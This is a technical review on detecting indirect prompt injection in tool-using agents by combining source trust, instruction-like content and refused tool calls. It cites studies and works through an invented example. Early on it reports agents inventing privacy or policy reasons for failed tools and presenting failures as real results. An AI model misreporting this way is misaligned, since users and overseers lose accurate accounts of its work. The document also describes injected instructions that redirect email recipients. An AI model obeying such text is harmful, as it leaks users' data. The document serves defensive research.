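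In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models tools that failed without an error, returning empty, malformed or incomplete data. No policy restricted the data. With a neutral system prompt, the agents invented a policy or privacy reason for the failure in 1 of 396 valid runs (0.25%). When Singh added a request to prioritise privacy and data security, the figure rose to 15 of 380 (3.95%). One agent blamed privacy and security protocols for its failure to retrieve a patient's allergy history.

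The opposite mistake was far more common. In 56.6% of the runs with the neutral prompt, the agents presented the failure as a real result, for example by reporting that no data existed. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3, so current models may behave differently. Singh also tested broken tools, not refused requests. Even so, a detector should identify denials from the policy layer's record, because searching the agent's answers for phrases such as "not authorised" could count refusals that never happened and miss real ones.

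### Discounting harmless refusals

Agents often break rules even when no one is attacking them. Yu and colleagues tested an unguarded agent on τ²-bench and found that, among calls that changed something, 66.3% violated the written policy in the airline tasks and 30.8% did in the retail tasks. The airline figure falls to 36.8% if one confirmation may cover several changes. An over-eager agent can therefore cause many denied requests without any injection.

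Retries inflate the count further. Yu and colleagues' agent often made new attempts after a refusal, and Singh found that the Llama models tended to get stuck in loops when a tool returned an unfamiliar error code. The detector should count refused calls as one if they use the same tool, have the same target and break the same rule. Ten attempts to email ticket A's "audit" address would then count once, but attempts to email three different outside addresses would count three times.

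Denials caused by missing permissions or new features follow recognisable patterns. If a new employee's account lacks access to customer records, denials occur across that employee's sessions, whatever the tickets contain. If the shop adds a cancellation tool without updating the policy, denials begin on the day of the release and affect many sessions. An attacker who submits the same ticket many times could cause a similar rise, so an analyst should check whether the affected sessions share any text.

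Comparing a refusal with the normal rate for the task helps with all of these causes. Suppose the policy layer has refused send_email in 2 of 4,000 sessions that summarised tickets (0.05%) and in 200 of 4,000 sessions that answered them (5%). The same refusal is then a hundred times rarer during a summary. Small samples need caution, because if n sessions contain no refusals, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 sessions.

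The shop can estimate these rates before a new policy goes live. Yu and colleagues run proposed rules over recorded sessions and calculate the share of each tool's calls in successful sessions that each rule would have refused. They flag a combination of rule and tool for repair if the share reaches 90%. In a telephone company's simulated support desk, one rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition applied to another tool would have refused none of 44 calls. Refusals of those payment requests would have been almost useless as evidence until someone fixed the rule.

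The last check is whether the refused value came from untrusted text. Value matching can often show this, but a match can be innocent. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to get the file's identifier from a search result, which the user's request allows. If the search result also contains an instruction to send a copy to another address, following it would add a recipient the user never authorised.

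SARA, the system in that paper, records whether an address appeared as ordinary contact information or as part of a request to send something there. An address from such a request deserves more weight. With SARA, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded in the four main tests, compared with 16% to 33% without it. These figures measure the effect of the whole system, not of this distinction alone.

### A second look at refused calls

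Sometimes the agent is right to use a recipient from untrusted text. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a report to the address in the meeting notes. The paper's policy layer, also called SPILLWAY, normally accepts an address if the user named it or a lookup tool returned it in a dedicated field, such as an email's sender. The address in the notes is in free text, where an attacker could also have written one, so SPILLWAY refuses it just as it would an injected address.

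A language model then checks whether the user's task implies the refused call's recipient, and whether the user requested its action and content. SPILLWAY releases the call only if both answers are yes, and it treats a missing answer as a no. The call that sends the report to the address in the meeting notes should pass. Ticket A's email should fail both checks because the employee asked only for a summary.

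An attacker can mislead this model. In one test, it approved a transfer to the attacker's account after a user had asked the agent to "pay the bill". SPILLWAY therefore also removes text that matches fixed injection patterns before the agent reads it, and never reconsiders a recipient found in the removed text.

With all these parts in place, none of 2,847 AgentDojo attacks on three models redirected an action to the attacker's target. The agents completed 52.2% of harmless tasks, compared with 54.0% without a defence. The removal step's patterns include the wording of the benchmark's own attack template, so these results overstate how well that step works. The evidence for the recipient check is stronger because the check doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. It also stopped every attack in a test on one model with both the removal step and the second look at recipients turned off.

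The second look seems to help only in some tasks. Lim and colleagues tested a version without it on the same model. Under attack, the agent completed 43.1% of banking tasks with the second look and 37.5% without it, but did no better with it on the other three groups of tasks. The comparison is approximate because the two results come from different builds. The second look added only 0.05 to 0.43 calls to the reviewing model per harmless run in the two groups of tasks for which the paper gives separate figures.

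Shavit's test of a similar review shows how a detector should use the review's decisions. The reviewing model sees the user's request, the plan and the agent's calls, but no tool outputs. When tools and arguments were limited and lookups were allowed freely, it released 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 malicious ones.

A release is therefore good evidence that the call was harmless. An upheld refusal is weak evidence of an attack. The model also upheld 21 of the 28 harmless refusals (75%), so an upheld refusal raises the odds of an attack by a factor of only about 1 / 0.75 = 1.3. The shop should use a second look mainly to dismiss refusals. A second look wouldn't help with ticket B if the agent had tried to cancel the order, because the employee asked only for a summary and the refusal would have been correct.

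### What can follow a refusal

After a refusal, the agent keeps working and can use what it learned from being refused. In Chinaei's example, the policy layer blocks an attempt to read a protected file, and the agent then tries to email an outsider that the file exists. The agent has read no protected data, but the wording of the refusal may have revealed that the file was there. An attacker could also request many files and record which requests are refused, or pass the result through a harmless tool before sending it out.

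ARM therefore links each refused call in its records to the next tool call, and it blocks any call it can trace back through such a link. ARM can't tell whether a refusal influenced the agent, so it assumes the refusal did. As Chinaei acknowledges, this assumption can block harmless calls that happen to follow a refusal and miss an attacker who waits a few steps.

The evidence for the method is thin because only one of Chinaei's three scenarios tests it. Blocking the next call also interferes with ordinary recovery from a denial. SPILLWAY's refusal message contains an instruction to repeat the call with values from the user's request, but ARM would block that corrected call.

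For a detector, marking later calls makes more sense than blocking them. After ticket A's email is refused, the detector can mark every later request in the session as it is logged, and the policy layer can hold any further email to an outside address for review. A refused call should never make a later one look legitimate. SARA follows this rule: it counts a call as evidence for later ones only if it allowed the call and the call succeeded. The agent's refused attempt to use the "audit" address therefore does not make that address more trusted.

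The policy layer can also reveal less to the agent by returning the same message whether a record is missing or forbidden, and keeping the full reason in a log that the agent can't read. However, vague messages may make it harder for the agent to finish legitimate work, which is why SARA returns the reason for each refusal. SPILLWAY's message is a reasonable compromise because it suggests what to do next without describing what the policy protects. None of these papers tests how much information a vaguer message keeps from an attacker or how many tasks it causes the agent to fail. The marks on later calls are still needed because even the vaguest message reveals that a call was refused.

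## Combining the three signals into one decision

By the end of a session, the detector has a source label and a content score for each text, and a list of requests that the policy layer refused. An engineer can turn these into a decision in three ways. A rule raises an alert only if all three signals appear in the right order. A weighted score gives each signal points and raises an alert when the total is high enough. A trained model learns the weights from labelled sessions. A rule is the sensible first choice because it needs no labelled attacks and an analyst can check each step by hand.

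### A rule that checks the order

The rule looks at each refused request and asks what the agent had read before making it:

```
for each request R that the policy layer refused:
    if the refusal depended on a content score:
        skip R
    suspects = tool outputs in the same session that
                 - the agent read before it made R
                 - have an untrusted source label
                 - have a content score above THRESHOLD
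    if suspects is empty:
        skip R
    stop the session and alert an analyst
    if a specific argument of R appears in a suspect
       and not in the user's request:
        mark the alert as strong
```

The order depends on when the agent made the request, not on when the policy layer returned its decision, because a slow decision could arrive after the agent had read something else. The first check prevents the detector from counting the content score twice. A "specific argument" is a value such as an email address or account number.

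The argument check matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the order of events alone doesn't show where an email's recipient came from. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a system that traces arguments back to untrusted text even when the agent picks the expected tool, since an attacker may change only the address or command.

Several published rules use two of the signals or something close to them. IntentGuard, the system in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025), can raise an alert when an instruction the model intends to follow comes from an untrusted part of its input. trackr.live's *Tool-Call Divergence*, a post for security teams, recommends an alert when a sensitive tool call follows untrusted content in the same conversation. Neither rule requires a denied tool request, so both can catch attacks that use permitted tools. But the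 second rule also fires whenever a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the result. The post suggests exempting pages that the user explicitly pointed to and predicts, without giving data, fewer than ten alerts a day for 200 users after some tuning.

A second post, trackr.live's *Indirect prompt injection in tool-calling agents*, includes a Splunk query for a similar rule, but the query has flaws. It matches any turn whose sources include an outside web address and whose tools include one of four that can send data. It doesn't check the order, so it also matches when the agent sent an email before opening the page. One of the four tools also fetches web pages, so opening an outside page will usually satisfy both conditions. Because the query recognises outside sources by their web address, it would treat a support ticket with only an ID number as internal.

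*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a more general form, in which an engineer lists the steps of an attack in order and sets how many must match. One of its patterns is reading sensitive data, encoding it and sending it out. The three signals would fit this form, with an alert when all three match and perhaps a weaker alert when only two do. But a count treats all pairs of signals alike, even though different pairs mean quite different things.

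### What each combination suggests

| Untrusted source | Instruction-like content | Denied request | Likely attack | Likely harmless cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | None, or one that the labels and the scorer both missed | Ordinary work | Log |
| Yes | No | No | A polite request or false fact that needs only permitted tools | Most sessions in a support queue | Log |
| No | Yes | No | An injection in a source with the wrong label, such as a saved note | A manual or a colleague's instructions | Log |
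| No | No | Yes | Unlikely | An agent's mistake, a strict rule or a forbidden request by an employee | Log, and check the rule |
| Yes | Yes | No | An injection that the agent ignored or carried out with permitted tools | A customer's request, such as ticket B | Log, and review a sample |
| Yes | No | Yes | A polite injection, such as ticket A | An over-eager agent | Review if the refused argument appears in the text; otherwise log |
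| No | Yes | Yes | An injection through a staff account or the agent's memory | An internal procedure that the agent may not carry out | Review |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An injection that the agent followed and the policy layer blocked | A customer's genuine request that the agent tried to carry out | Stop the session |

A "yes" under instruction-like content means the score is above the threshold. Ticket A plainly contains an instruction, but it scored only 0.3 and is marked "no", so the strict rule would miss it.

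The policy determines how many attacks end up in the rows without a denial. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that use tools the task already needs, mostly by changing an argument. Checks on the tool, including an allowlist, blocked none of the attacked calls, and only checks on arguments blocked any. A shop that grants tools for each task but doesn't limit recipients would see no denial in such attacks.

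A team can also add decoy tools, which produce denials with few harmless causes. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes decoys with names such as "admin_shell", which do nothing and which no normal task needs. The paper treats any call to one as a confirmed injection and assumes a precision of 100%, but its main experiments don't cover the decoys. A confused agent might also try one when its usual tools fail. Decoys can't help with ticket A, whose writer wants the agent to use its real email tool.

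### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a large company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day. In 20 of them, the agent complies with an injection from an untrusted source. All the figures in this example are invented.

The content scorer flags 70% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless sessions, which gives 14 hits and about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision is 14 / 1,014, or 1.4%.

Forty percent of the harmless sessions read untrusted text. If the detector also requires an untrusted source, 400 false alarms remain and it still catches the same 14 attacks, so precision rises to 14 / 414, or 3.4%.

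The policy layer refuses a request in 0.5% of those 400 harmless sessions and in 60% of the 14 detected attacks. If the detector also requires a denial, it raises 2 false alarms and catches 8.4 attacks on average. Precision is then 8.4 / 10.4, or 81%, but recall falls from 14 / 20, or 70%, to 8.4 / 20, or 42%.

| Signals required | False alarms a day | Attacks caught a day | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
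| Content | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% | 70% |
| Content and source | 400 | 14 | 3.4% | 70% |
| Content, source and denial | 2 | 8.4 | 81% | 42% |
| The same, if 5% of flagged harmless sessions have a denial | 20 | 8.4 | 30% | 42% |

The denied tool request contributes most to the decision. Every session in the shop's support queue reads tickets, so the source label would only help show which text an argument in a denied request came from.

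The 60% is the figure most likely to differ between companies. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small Qwen models behind a policy layer that allowed only what each task required. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of the attacks, and the policy layer let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%, so it stopped about 98% and 91% of the attacks the models tried to carry out. The test covered only 13 kinds of task, and its attacks were prewritten. A policy that checks only tools would stop none of the attacks from *Beyond Instruction Override*.

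The scorer's recall may also be lower than 70% on attacks that succeed. Crude injections are easy to flag, but a good model tends to ignore them, while polite ones are more likely to get past both the scorer and the model. In Gupta and Tembey's tests, some detectors were much worse at spotting the injections that a model followed. A team should therefore measure the scorer's recall on attacks that its own agent followed.

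### When signals appear together in harmless sessions

In the last row of the example, harmless sessions with a high content score also have more denials. This raises the false alarms from 2 to 20 and lowers precision from 81% to 30%, although the scorer and the number of attacks are unchanged.

This is quite likely because one harmless cause can produce both signals, such as when an agent tries to carry out the cancellation in ticket B. Customers who ask for something are more likely to trigger both signals than customers who only report a problem.

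The source label can depend on the content score too. The drop from 1,000 false alarms to 400 assumes that flagged sessions read outside text no more often than others. If 90% of flagged sessions read outside text, 900 false alarms remain. If 0.5% of those also have a denied tool request, 4.5 false alarms remain and precision is 65%.

The company can measure this from its own logs. In a week, about 2,800 harmless sessions would have both a high content score and untrusted text. At a denial rate of 0.5%, 14 of them would have a denied request, and at 5%, 140 would. About 59 real attacks would also have denied requests, so an analyst has to read all the sessions with denials and set the attacks aside before counting. Multiplying the overall rates of the signals would not reveal the problem.

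*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured a related kind of dependence by running several checks on 560 agent actions that ought to be blocked. A layer of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 0.134 × 0.105 = 1.4% of the actions, and both actually missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their mistakes were independent, but they both missed 5.2%.

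Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would give the same result:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the share of actions that all the layers missed, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added the equivalent of about a third of an independent layer. The rules and one judge together were equivalent to about two independent layers.

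These numbers cover missed attacks, not false alarms, and no attacker adapted to the checks, so they don't transfer directly to the three signals. They do suggest that a second content classifier will add less than its accuracy alone implies, while a refusal based on fixed rules adds a different kind of evidence. An engineer should therefore judge a new signal by what it adds to the others. Yang found, for example, that a pack of extra rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count, but caught no action that any group of three judges had missed.

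### Sorting alerts into tiers

A detector that required all three signals would miss 11.6 of the example's 20 attacks. Lowering the content threshold for every session would recover some of them but bring back many false alarms. It is better to treat the other combinations of signals as weaker alerts.

If 60% of the six attacks that the content scorer missed also have a denial, that is 3.6 attacks a day. But about 198 harmless sessions would also combine untrusted text, a low score and a denial, so the precision is only 1.8%. The argument check would raise precision to 22% if the refused argument appeared in the untrusted text in 80% of these attacks and 5% of these harmless sessions. Reviewing only the matches would then give 2.9 attacks and about 10 false alarms a day.

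| Evidence | Attacks a day | Harmless sessions a day | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 8.4 | 2 | Stop the session |
| Untrusted text, low score, denial and matching argument | 2.9 | 10 | Review |
| Untrusted text and high score, but no denial | 5.6 | 398 | Log, and review a sample |
| Anything else | 3.1 | About 99,570 | Log |

Stopping and reviewing together now cover 11.3 attacks, or 56%, with about 12 false alarms a day. The mistaken stops interrupt only two harmless sessions. If the signals turn out to be dependent and mistaken stops rise to 20, the company can stop only the sessions with strong alerts, in which the argument matches, and review the rest.

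The source label alone would send far too many sessions to review. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a policy that sent riskier actions to a human reviewer, with a lower risk threshold for sessions that had read untrusted text. With a fully compromised model, the policy cut the attack success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%. But it also produced 0.57 reviews per harmless task, or about 57,000 a day for a company the size of the one in the example. The simulation assumed a reviewer error rate and, like the example, that 40% of harmless sessions read untrusted text.

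A language model can check the middle tiers before a person does. Sequeira and Iqbal give their judge the user's request, the proposed call, the origin of each argument and an excerpt from each source. They also include text that the agent read but didn't name as a source, in case the agent's account is wrong. The same layout would suit an analyst's alert screen. The second check still has to run on every false alarm, as *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes. In the example, the third tier would need about 400 checks a day, which is manageable for a model but not for most security teams.

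### A weighted score

A rule with a threshold treats a content score just below that threshold the same as a score of zero, while a weighted score can preserve the difference.

One way to set the weights is to divide the share of attacks that show a signal by the share of harmless sessions that show it. In the example, a high content score has a ratio of 70% / 1% = 70, an untrusted source 100% / 40% = 2.5, and a denial 60% / 0.5% = 120. Multiplying these by the odds of an attack before any signal gives the odds afterwards:

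(20 / 99,980) × 70 × 2.5 × 120 ≈ 4.2

Odds of 4.2 to 1 are a probability of 81%, the same as the precision in the table. Software usually adds the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, so the score is a sum of points.

Ticket A shows the advantage over the strict rule, which would have skipped this session. Suppose its score of 0.3 falls in a middle band that contains 20% of attacks and 4% of harmless sessions, a ratio of 5. Combined with an untrusted source and a denial, this score gives odds of about 0.30, or a probability of 23%. A matching argument has a ratio of 80% / 5% = 16, which raises the probability to 83%.

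Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within attacks and within harmless sessions. If 5% of harmless sessions with a high content score also have a denial, the denial's ratio among high-scoring sessions is 60% / 5% = 12, not 120. The team can avoid much of this error by calculating each ratio only on sessions that already show the earlier signals.

The formula used to combine signals can matter as much as the signals themselves. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, combined weak signals in simulated security logs from a large technology company. With ten false alarms allowed a day, adding the signals' scores found 2% of the attacks, noisy-OR found 10%, and noisy-OR with less weight for signals that fire often found 49%. The attacks were intrusions such as stolen sessions and misuse of privileges, not prompt injections, so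 the figures are weak evidence of how well a detector for agents would perform.

Noisy-OR treats each signal as a separate chance that something is wrong:

risk = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)(1 − w₃)

In Canale's better version, each weight is w = s / (1 + f/10), where s is the signal's score and f is how often its rule fires in a day. Suppose all three signals in the shop score 0.9, and in one day the source label fires 1,000 times, a high content score 10 times and a refused email once. Their weights are about 0.01, 0.45 and 0.82. A session with only the first two signals has a risk of 0.46, and a session with all three has a risk of 0.90. Without the discount for frequency, the first two would give a risk of 0.99, and half the support queue might raise an alert.

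The refused email alone would score 0.82, so a high score doesn't mean that all three signals are present. The shop could use the rule to decide which sessions to stop and the score to decide which ones an analyst reads first.

Old evidence should also lose weight. In Canale's simulation, risk halved after a set time, and lengthening that time from 1 hour to 24 raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day. An all-day agent session has the same problem, because the agent will almost certainly have read something suspicious before any refusal. The trackr.live post recommends limiting sessions to 30 minutes. Where that isn't practical, the detector can give less weight to text the agent read many steps earlier, unless the text matches an argument in a refused tool request.

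### A trained model over the separate scores

A trained model can learn how much weight to give each signal, and that some signals are stronger evidence together than separately. The usual method is stacking, which feeds the separate detectors' outputs into a small model. In Canale's simulation, a stacked model increased the share of attacks detected by 14 percentage points.

Training a model to combine the signals requires labelled attacks, and most teams have very few that their own agent complied with. They can stage attacks instead, but the model may learn how the staged sessions differ from normal ones. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports that statistics such as the position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the usual test, without any information about the injection itself.

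Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on whole sessions of tool calls. With only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, the AUROC was about 0.64. Adding the text of arguments and responses raised it to between 0.89 and 0.975, depending on the detector. But the harmless sessions came from eight language models and the attacked ones from just one, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise that model. When training and test data shared tasks, the AUROC with metadata alone rose to 0.90, which suggests that the detector had memorised tasks. The inputs did not include source labels or denied tool requests.

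### The email-agent study

The closest published test of a trained combination for indirect prompt injection is *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, from September 2026. Hashmi, Patel and Yin follow an attack through several stages, from the agent's retrieval of an email to the harmful action. Their data come mainly from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people sent emails to an AI assistant and tried to make it send a message of their choice. The share of submissions that reached each stage was:

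| Phase | Submissions | Agent retrieved the email | Email passed the defence | Agent called the tool | Attack fully succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370,724 | 97.74% | 50.62% | 11.11% | 0.814% |
| 2 | 90,916 | 99.88% | 48.50% | 6.31% | 0.337% |

Across both phases, 49.66% of the emails reached the agent but the defence detected them, 46.80% passed the defence without causing a tool call, and 0.72% succeeded completely. Another 0.71% led to a call with the wrong content, and 0.27% to one with the wrong recipient. Only the last three groups, 1.7% of submissions in total, both passed the defence and caused a tool call. Since about 10% of submissions caused a tool call overall, most tool calls must have followed emails that the defence had detected. Suspicious text and attempted actions therefore often appeared together, and a combined detector relies on this overlap.

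The detector uses a text classifier to score the wording, and four or five further classifiers to estimate whether the email will reach each later stage. Fixed rules check for features such as disguised text and instructions to override earlier ones. "Action and context" checks compare the user's request with the email, such as whether the email introduces a new recipient or calls for a tool that the request doesn't. A logistic model then combines all the scores into one.

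Hashmi and colleagues measure the result with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the invented example, content alone has an F1 of 0.03 and all three signals together have 0.55. Mean F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores on five benchmarks. The study sets thresholds in two ways. The "review" threshold gives the best F1 on validation data, and the "strict" threshold keeps false alarms on NotInject low. The researchers then removed or changed parts of the detector to see what each contributed, which is called an ablation:

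| Version | Threshold | Mean F1 | NotInject flagged | NVIDIA attacks caught | BIPIA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected stages | Review | 0.643 ± 0.002 | 27.73% | 100.0% | 0.745 |
| All stages | Review | 0.643 ± 0.003 | 27.14% | 100.0% | 0.744 |
| Text and rules only | Strict | 0.281 ± 0.149 | 0.88% | 4.01% | 0.182 |
| All stages | Strict | 0.348 ± 0.096 | 1.77% | 12.40% | 0.183 |
| Action and context only | Strict | 0.386 ± 0.024 | 0.88% | 2.33% | 0.735 |
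| Selected stages, action and context | Strict | 0.400 ± 0.057 | 2.36% | 2.33% | 0.733 |
| All stages, action and context | Strict | 0.406 ± 0.057 | 2.06% | 2.33% | 0.732 |
| Non-linear combining model | Strict | 0.347 ± 0.034 | 1.47% | 21.72% | 0.785 |

The "±" figures are standard deviations over three splits of the NotInject data. "Selected stages" omits the classifier for full success or gives it less weight, because it had few training examples. The NVIDIA set contains only injections against agents, so a detector that flagged everything would catch 100% of them.

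Adding the action and context checks to all the stages raised mean F1 from 0.348 to 0.406. The gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the 0.348 figure, so it could be partly luck. It also seems to come entirely from one benchmark, BIPIA, where F1 rose by 0.55. That would raise an average of five benchmarks by 0.11, but the average rose by only 0.06. If BIPIA is one of the five, as it appears to be, the other scores must have fallen overall. The share of NVIDIA attacks caught fell from 12.40% to 2.33%. The checks clearly helped with BIPIA's emails and documents, but these results are weak evidence that they help agents in general.

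The best of five ready-made detectors, ProtectAIv2, had a mean F1 of 0.216. The comparison favours the new detector because its training data included LLMail-Inject and BIPIA, while the ready-made ones received no further training. A general judge, GPT-4.1 mini, had a higher mean F1 than the new detector. The judge caught 75% of the NVIDIA attacks and flagged under 2% of NotInject, but did worse on BIPIA. The new detector's main advantage over the judge is that it runs locally, without calling a language model for each email.

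The result on false alarms is stronger. A text classifier trained on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA flagged 65.2% of NotInject's harmless sentences. Adding other NotInject sentences to the training data cut this to 0.6%, while F1 on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. Raising a threshold instead reduced detection much more. A classifier trained on LLMail-Inject caught only 36.9% of BIPIA's attacks when its threshold was high enough to cut false alarms on NotInject to about 5%. As with InjecGuard, the similarity between training and test sentences probably inflates the improvement, but adding hard negatives still looks worthwhile.

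Signals that compare texts were also more robust to changes in wording. The researchers replaced the target address, the word "confirmation" and the tool's name in 500 attacks. Recall fell from 0.928 to 0.916 when the detector used selected stages and the action and context checks, and from 0.824 to 0.554 when it used only text and rules. An attacker who knew the model's weights could still reduce recall by padding an email with words such as "please" and "design", which the model associates with harmless text.

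The paper concludes that it is easier to judge a tool call's arguments than to predict whether an email will cause a call. On the second phase of the challenge, the classifier that predicted whether the recipient was right had an F1 of 0.939, but its AUROC was only 0.625, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Most tool calls had the right recipient, so a classifier that labeled nearly every recipient as right would also get a high F1. This result therefore doesn't establish the conclusion, which may still be right.

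F1 also depends on the base rate. Attacks make up at least 35% of the examples in four of the study's datasets but only 0.02% of sessions in the invented example, so precision would be far lower in the invented example at the same false-positive rate.

The study does not test denials. Its labels record whether the agent called a tool and with what arguments, but not whether a policy layer refused the call.

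### No measurement of all three signals

No published study appears to have tested a detector that combines source trust, instruction-like content and denied tool requests. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends combining probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, with fixed rules, but gives no detection rates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists source restrictions, injection screening and task-specific tools, but says that its sources contain no measured result for the full set.

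The policy layer in *LivePI* comes closest to combining the three signals. It considers an injection detector's scores, whether the session has touched sensitive resources, and how many calls the layer has already blocked. The session marking records what the agent has accessed rather than who wrote the text it read. The layer also combines the evidence differently, because any one rule can block a call and the strictest decision applies. This catches more attacks than blocking only when every signal is present, but each new rule can add false alarms.

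None of the benchmark's 169 attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex with the full defence on, compared with 27.2% without it. The defence sent 8 of 899 harmless tool calls to a person and blocked one. The researchers wrote seven of its rules for the kinds of resource the attacks targeted, and many tools in the harmless test fell outside those rules. They also report results only for the full defence, so readers can't tell how much the detector scores or the count of blocked calls contributed.

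A proper test would record all three signals in every session and report how often each of the eight combinations occurs in attacks and in harmless sessions. Until someone publishes one, the 81% and 30% in the example are only illustrations, and a team has to measure its own figures.

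## Testing the detector before relying on it

Only a running agent can produce a denied tool request, so a full test of the detector needs whole sessions, which are slow to produce and hard to label. It makes sense to test the content scorer first, since that needs only single tool outputs.

### Harmless outputs and planted attacks

Liu produced harmless outputs without running an agent. AgentDojo includes the correct tool calls for each of its tasks, so Liu's software made those calls in the simulated mailbox, calendar or bank and saved the outputs. These environments contained no planted attacks, so every output was certain to be harmless. This method gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

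An analyst can search the shop's logs for past sessions that went well, and software can repeat their tool calls on a copy of the ticket system. The copy should return outputs in exactly the format the agent normally receives, because markup and field names alone can cause false alarms.

The engineer adds an attack by writing it into a field that an outsider controls, then repeats the calls and compares each output with the one from the clean run. Timestamps and random ID numbers must be set to the same values in both runs, because they would also change the outputs. Any output that still differs contains the attack. Searching for the attack's wording is less reliable, because AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output, and the search may then find no match.

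Test results can depend on which field contains the attack. τ-bench has no built-in place for one, so Liu used product names, which outside sellers write on a marketplace. Liu notes that different detectors might have done better if the attacks had been in reviews or seller messages. The shop should plant attacks in every field an outsider can fill in, including subject lines, display names and attachments.

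### Harmless text that resembles an attack

The test also needs hard negatives, such as pages from a security manual and tickets like B. Their source matters a lot, as Shire and Kim found in *PIDS-Bench*. One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but misclassified about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Adding hard negatives to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on prompts prepared for the benchmark, but many false alarms remained on the public prompts. Adding more hard negatives of the same kind didn't help.

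Shire and Kim also tried every threshold, but none of the three detectors they trained combined an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. At the best settings, the rate was 23% to 28%. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the figures don't estimate false alarms in normal use. But the figures do suggest that the shop should collect hard negatives from real text, such as its own security manual, the IT department's phishing warnings and old tickets in which customers asked staff to ignore or cancel something.

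*PIDS-Bench* also tests detectors on disguised attacks, such as those with look-alike letters or invisible characters, and on texts about unfamiliar subjects. One detector found only 43.5% of the attacks in computer code but nearly all attacks elsewhere. Another found as many attacks as usual in legal text but flagged 25% of the harmless legal text. These differences are another reason to report results separately for each channel. The benchmark covers only single English prompts and attacks that don't adapt to the detector.

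### Whole sessions and real denials

Replayed calls almost never produce a denial, because they are the calls a correct agent would make. To get denials, the engineer runs the agent in a sandbox with the production model, prompt, tools and policy layer, but with a mail server that delivers nothing. Each task has a clean version, a version with an attack, and a version with a hard negative in the same place as the attack, and each version should run several times.

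Each attack should have its own target, such as a new email address, so that a request to email that address shows the agent complied with the attack. Using new addresses also keeps the detector from learning to recognise a repeated one. AgentDojo uses a single attacker account throughout each simulated application, and Kale and Vishwanath warn in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that a detector may partly be recognising that account.

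Labels should come from the agent's tool requests, not from what it writes. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, reports that explicit refusals were rare across 41,824 attacked runs with 19 models. If the agent doesn't mention an attack, its answer to the user may be much the same whether it ignored the attack or followed it.

A well-trained agent may follow so few attacks that the test produces hardly any denials. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. At those rates, a team would need about 590 to 10,000 attempts to get 50 successful attacks. The shop's own rate could be higher or lower, because the contestants could see the whole conversation, which made success easier,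 but also had to conceal the attack, which made it harder.

If too few attacks work, the test software can make the attacker's request itself after the agent has read the text. This checks whether the policy layer refuses the request, whether the log keeps the events in order, and whether the detector connects them. These staged sessions don't measure how often the agent complies, so the team should report them separately.

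### Later data and unfamiliar attacks

Tuning and testing need separate data. Splitting the sessions at random can overstate the detector's performance, because near-copies of the same ticket or attack can end up in both sets. It is better to tune on earlier months, test on a later one, and keep at least one whole family of attacks out of the tuning data. For example, the shop can tune on injected requests to email data and test on injected requests to change an order.

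Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much worse probes perform on datasets they weren't trained on. The study used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, and used AUROC to score how well the probes ranked attacks above harmless texts. A probe on a Llama model had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

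Results for single datasets varied much more. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, the probe on the Llama model caught 98.9% of them and the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

The probes could have used a shortcut, which was to recognise the dataset a text came from. A separate classifier could do this 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the 17 datasets in the main comparison contained only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising one of those was enough to classify the text correctly. However, Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the whole gap, because removing 14 of the features involved hardly changed the result. The shop would create the same shortcut if engineers wrote all its attack tickets and real customers wrote all the harmless ones.

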